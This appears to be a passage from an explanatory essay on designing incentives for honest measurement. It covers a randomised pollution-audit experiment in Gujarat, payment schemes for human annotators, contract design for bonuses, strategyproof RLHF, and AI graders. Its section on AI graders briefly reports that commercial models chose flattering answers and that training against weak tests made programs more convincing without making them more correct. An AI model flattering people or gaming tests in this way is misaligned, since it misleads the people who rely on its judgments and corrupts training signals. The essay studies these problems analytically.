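| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Random assignment |
| Payment | By the plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | From a common pool, a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None used to monitor auditors | Unannounced, for 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year |

According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a full audit cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Many auditors under the old system evidently charged too little to cover the cost of taking all the readings they reported.

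Independent technical staff checked the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Under the old system, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For particulate matter, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit, but 59 percent did. Only 19 percent of plants belonged just below the limit, but auditors placed nearly three-quarters there, where a reading passes the plant without looking suspiciously low.

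The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one, so better auditors can't explain the result. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Some distortion remained, since readings still bunched a little below the limit.

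Under the old system, an auditor caught cheating could lose certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the regulator thought the reports were useless and barely looked at them. Such rules seem to achieve little unless someone repeats the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues tested all the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy improved reporting in the second year. In 2015, Gujarat's regulator began requiring that auditors be randomly assigned, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

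The design could fairly easily be applied to diagnosis codes. CMS could assign reviewers to insurers at random and pay them from a common fund. The evidence on a home-visit program, for example, would then no longer come from a review reported by the company that runs it. An AI developer could similarly pay a second firm a flat fee to check a random fifth of each vendor's labels, without saying where they came from. The obvious drawback is cost, since fees in Gujarat nearly doubled and the repeat measurements were an extra expense.

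The method works best when a second measurement can show that the first was wrong. A second instrument reading can reveal a false report of smoke from a chimney, even though the smoke changes somewhat in two weeks. The method works less well for preferences between chatbot answers, because two annotators who disagree may both be honest.

### Can a vendor pay for honest opinions?

Paying annotators to agree with each other tempts those with unusual opinions to hide them. Economists have designed payments that remove this temptation without needing an answer key. The best known is peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005).

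Suppose annotators judge whether chatbot replies are helpful. Half of the replies are popular, and 90 percent of careful annotators would call them helpful. The other half are divisive, and only 50 percent would. Annotators know these figures but not which kind of reply they are reading. An annotator who finds a reply unhelpful should conclude that it is probably divisive (the chance is five in six), but should still expect about 57 percent of others to call it helpful. A payment for agreement would therefore reward this annotator for calling the reply helpful despite thinking otherwise.

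Peer prediction instead treats each answer as a forecast of what a second annotator will say. A "yes" counts as a forecast of 76 percent that the second annotator will say yes, and a "no" counts as a forecast of 57 percent. These are the beliefs that an honest person with each opinion would hold. The vendor then pays, in dollars,

1 − (result − forecast)²

where the result is 1 if the second annotator says yes and 0 otherwise. The annotator who finds the reply unhelpful can expect to earn:

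| Second annotator's behavior | Answer "no" (honest) | Answer "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly | 75.4 cents | 71.8 cents |
| Always says yes | 81.2 cents | 94.1 cents |

Annotators earn more by answering honestly if everyone else does too. But if everyone says yes to everything, each annotator earns 94.1 cents, compared with an average of 79.8 cents when everyone reads carefully and answers truthfully. Game theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because nobody can gain by changing their answer alone and the answers carry no information. Even when everyone else is honest, an annotator in this example who always says yes without reading earns 78.7 cents, only about a cent less than a careful one.

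The method in Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) rewards two annotators for agreeing about the same reply and subtracts a penalty when their answers to different replies match. In the example, honest annotators agree on the same reply 66 percent of the time and match across different replies 58 percent of the time, so they score 8 points. Annotators who always say yes score 100 minus 100, or zero. However, annotators who share a shortcut can still outscore honest ones. If half of the replies are long and everyone says yes to those and no to the rest, they agree on every reply but match across different replies only half the time. They score 50 points, about six times as much as honest annotators.

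**Bayesian truth serum** is a related method, introduced by the psychologist Dražen Prelec in 2004. It asks annotators for their own opinion and for a prediction of how others will answer. It then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, by

ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

and separately rewards accurate predictions. (The average is a geometric mean.) For a divisive reply, 50 percent of annotators say no, but the average prediction for "no" is only about 32 percent. Each "no" therefore earns 0.43 points, while each "yes" loses 0.27. For a popular reply the signs are reversed, and "no" loses 0.95 points while "yes" earns 0.20. An annotator who finds a reply unhelpful can't be sure which case applies, but expects to gain about 0.20 points by saying so and to lose about 0.19 by saying yes.

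Unlike the original form of peer prediction, this method doesn't require the vendor to know the annotators' beliefs in advance, but it needs many annotators for each reply, and they must start with similar beliefs. It still has uninformative equilibria, such as everyone answering yes and predicting that everyone will.

The evidence from real people is mixed. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested peer prediction, a payment scheme meant to prevent dishonest answers, in a repeated online game. Players paid this way learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, while most players told the truth when their pay didn't depend on matching anyone.

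The truth serum has had better results. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices and told some of them that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as scored by the serum. Of these, 1.7 percent admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6 percent of the others. Nobody knows the true rate. The respondents also couldn't easily have worked out their own scores, so the effect may come mainly from being told that honesty would be rewarded. Shaw and colleagues, in the experiment described earlier, also had success with a version of the truth serum, the scheme that asked workers to think about others' answers, but those questions had correct answers.

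Liu and colleagues object to methods that compare annotators with each other for the same reason they object to expert checks. The objection is strongest against simply paying annotators when they agree. Peer prediction can reward honest dissent, as the example shows, but only when annotators have roughly the same idea of how opinions vary. A vendor whose annotators come from many countries and professions can't assume this.

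### How should a bonus depend on the checks?

Liu and colleagues model the problem as one of contract design. A developer chooses a pay rule, and the annotator then weighs pay against effort to choose η, the share of items to judge carefully. The developer sees only the results of n checks, not η itself. Liu and colleagues examine how far the developer falls short of the ideal case, in which the developer can see η and base pay directly on it.

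The answer depends on the form of the contract. A binary contract pays a fixed bonus to anyone whose score passes a cutoff. A linear contract pays a little more for each check passed. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to

- 1 / √(I × n × log n) under the best binary contract
- 1 / (I × n) under the best linear contract

where I is the Fisher information of a check, a measure of how much one result reveals about η. Raising n from 100 to 400 cuts the shortfall to a quarter under a linear contract, but only to about 44 percent under a binary one. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract of any form can improve on the linear rate.

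Earlier theory favored binary contracts but assumed that workers choose between a few distinct levels of effort. If annotators could only be careful or careless, a cutoff would separate the two groups almost perfectly. Real annotators can be slightly more or less careful, and a cutoff gives those well above or far below it little reason to improve. The wheelchair-access experiment described earlier used such a cutoff, and its bonus had only a small effect.

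The choice of check also matters. Suppose an annotator is careful on half of the items, and 70 percent of careful people prefer answer A. Showing this annotator one item twice then gives about as much Fisher information as 50 checks against a randomly chosen reviewer. If 90 percent of careful people prefer A, it gives only about as much as three such checks.

These ratios assume that careful annotators always repeat their choices, but the inconsistent ratings described in the previous section suggest that many don't. The contract results come from theory and numerical calculation, so a trial with paid annotators would be a sensible next step.

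### Making the combined result harder to manipulate

All these payment schemes assume that annotators care about money and effort, but some annotators also care about what the model will say. For them, ordinary RLHF can reward dishonesty even if their pay is perfectly designed. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with an example of two labelers.

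Suppose one labeler cares only about how detailed an answer is, and another only about how warm it is. The developer fits a reward function to each labeler's choices, adds the two functions, and picks the answer with the highest total.

| | Balanced answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Warmth | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Total if the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 |

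With honest labels, the balanced answer wins and each labeler gets a value of 0.5. If the first labeler chooses as if they had an equally strong dislike of warmth, the detailed answer wins, and the first labeler's value rises to 0.75 while the second's falls to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a single strategic labeler can ruin the result for almost everyone by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

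A method is called strategyproof if no labeler can ever gain by misreporting. With k labelers, every strategyproof method can, in the worst case, do k times worse than the best possible policy, measured by the labelers' average satisfaction. With ten labelers, that means a tenth of the achievable satisfaction. The typical loss could be much smaller. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, by which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

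Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. They fit a separate reward function for each labeler and take the median of the labelers' weights on each feature. If five labelers give warmth weights of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both the mean and the median are 2. If the last labeler exaggerates and reports 40, the mean rises to 9.2 but the median stays at 2. Because each weight is an estimate, they compute a range of plausible medians and choose the policy with the highest worst-case reward across that range.

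The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the model can adjust each feature independently. The example above violates this assumption because the developer must choose between two answers and can gain detail only by giving up warmth. The method also assumes that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features, but real reward models are large neural networks.

When these assumptions hold, the most that a labeler can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler. It also depends on how well those comparisons cover everything the model might do. The loss of quality is at most proportional to

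√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

leaving out logarithmic factors and the quality of coverage. The first term is the price of using a median instead of an average, and it falls as the number of labelers grows. The second comes from errors in estimating each labeler's weights, and it grows with the number of labelers. To keep it constant after doubling the number of labelers, a developer would need four times as many comparisons from each one, or eight times as many in total. The extra factor of k remains even if all the labelers want the same thing.

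This protection is probably unnecessary for most paid annotators, since one person among thousands has little influence over the model and little reason to care about it. It could be more useful when a few experts write the rubrics, or when members of the public with strong political views supply the ratings.

Taking the median of labelers' fitted rewards, rather than the mean, reduces the distortion from haste when a minority of labelers use the same shortcut, but increases it when a majority do. Suppose no labeler cares about length, but some use it as a shortcut, which gives length a weight of 2 in their fitted rewards. If two of five labelers do this, the median weight is 0 and the mean is 0.8. If three do, the median is 2 and the mean is 1.2. Fitting each labeler separately also requires a record of who made each choice, which public datasets often lack.

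Like the corrections for label noise discussed earlier, this method changes only how the developer uses the labels, so annotators who rush would still have the same reason to do so.

### What if no person does the labeling?

Developers can grade answers with an AI model instead of paid annotators. The model isn't paid for its labels, so pay can't distort them directly. It costs little per item, can apply the same written instructions to every answer, and can compare each pair of answers in both orders to check whether the order affects its judgment.

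A grader trained on human ratings can still inherit the raters' shortcuts, and the commercial models described in the previous section chose flattering answers far more often than people did. The grader also repeats its mistakes across the whole dataset. If a thousand annotators have different quirks, many of the quirks cancel out, but one grader's preference for confident answers affects every comparison in the same direction.

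Several checks also become much less useful. Copies of the same model will usually agree whether or not they are right, so peer prediction reveals little. A grader that gives the same output every time passes any consistency test. Financial interests also remain, because someone still chooses the grader and writes its instructions. A company that sells training data and supplies the grader that approves it has the same conflict of interest as an auditor hired by the factory it audits.

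Automatic checks avoid human judgment more completely, but only for the properties they test. Whether a program passes a test doesn't depend on what anyone was paid. But in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on the two easiest tests made programs more convincing without making them noticeably more correct. Checking answers to mathematics problems requires answer keys, which can be wrong for the reasons described earlier.

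Laboratory results are the closest equivalent for diagnoses. MedPAC describes a study by Oseran and colleagues (2025) that used medical records and laboratory data to compare people of the same age and sex. Obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare, although private plans report both far more often for payment. Diabetes was more common in private plans. These results make it unlikely that sicker members explain the extra obesity and kidney disease codes, but they don't show whether private plans report too many cases or traditional Medicare too few.

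Payment could distort measurements too. If Medicare based payments on kidney test results, insurers could arrange more tests and report the worst result. Laboratory data also leave out people who haven't been tested.

A developer who uses an AI grader could spend some of the savings on a small number of careful human labels. Suppose human labels for 100,000 comparisons would have cost $3 each, or $300,000. Labeling 1,100 randomly chosen comparisons at $30 each would cost $33,000 and show, to within about 3 percentage points, how often people prefer the longer or more flattering answer. The developer could then compare that rate with the grader's choices on the same pairs. About 100 comparisons would be enough to reveal a gap as large as the one for flattery. Hourly pay, independent checking and enough time to verify the facts would do the most good on these labels, because each one would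 have a lot of influence.
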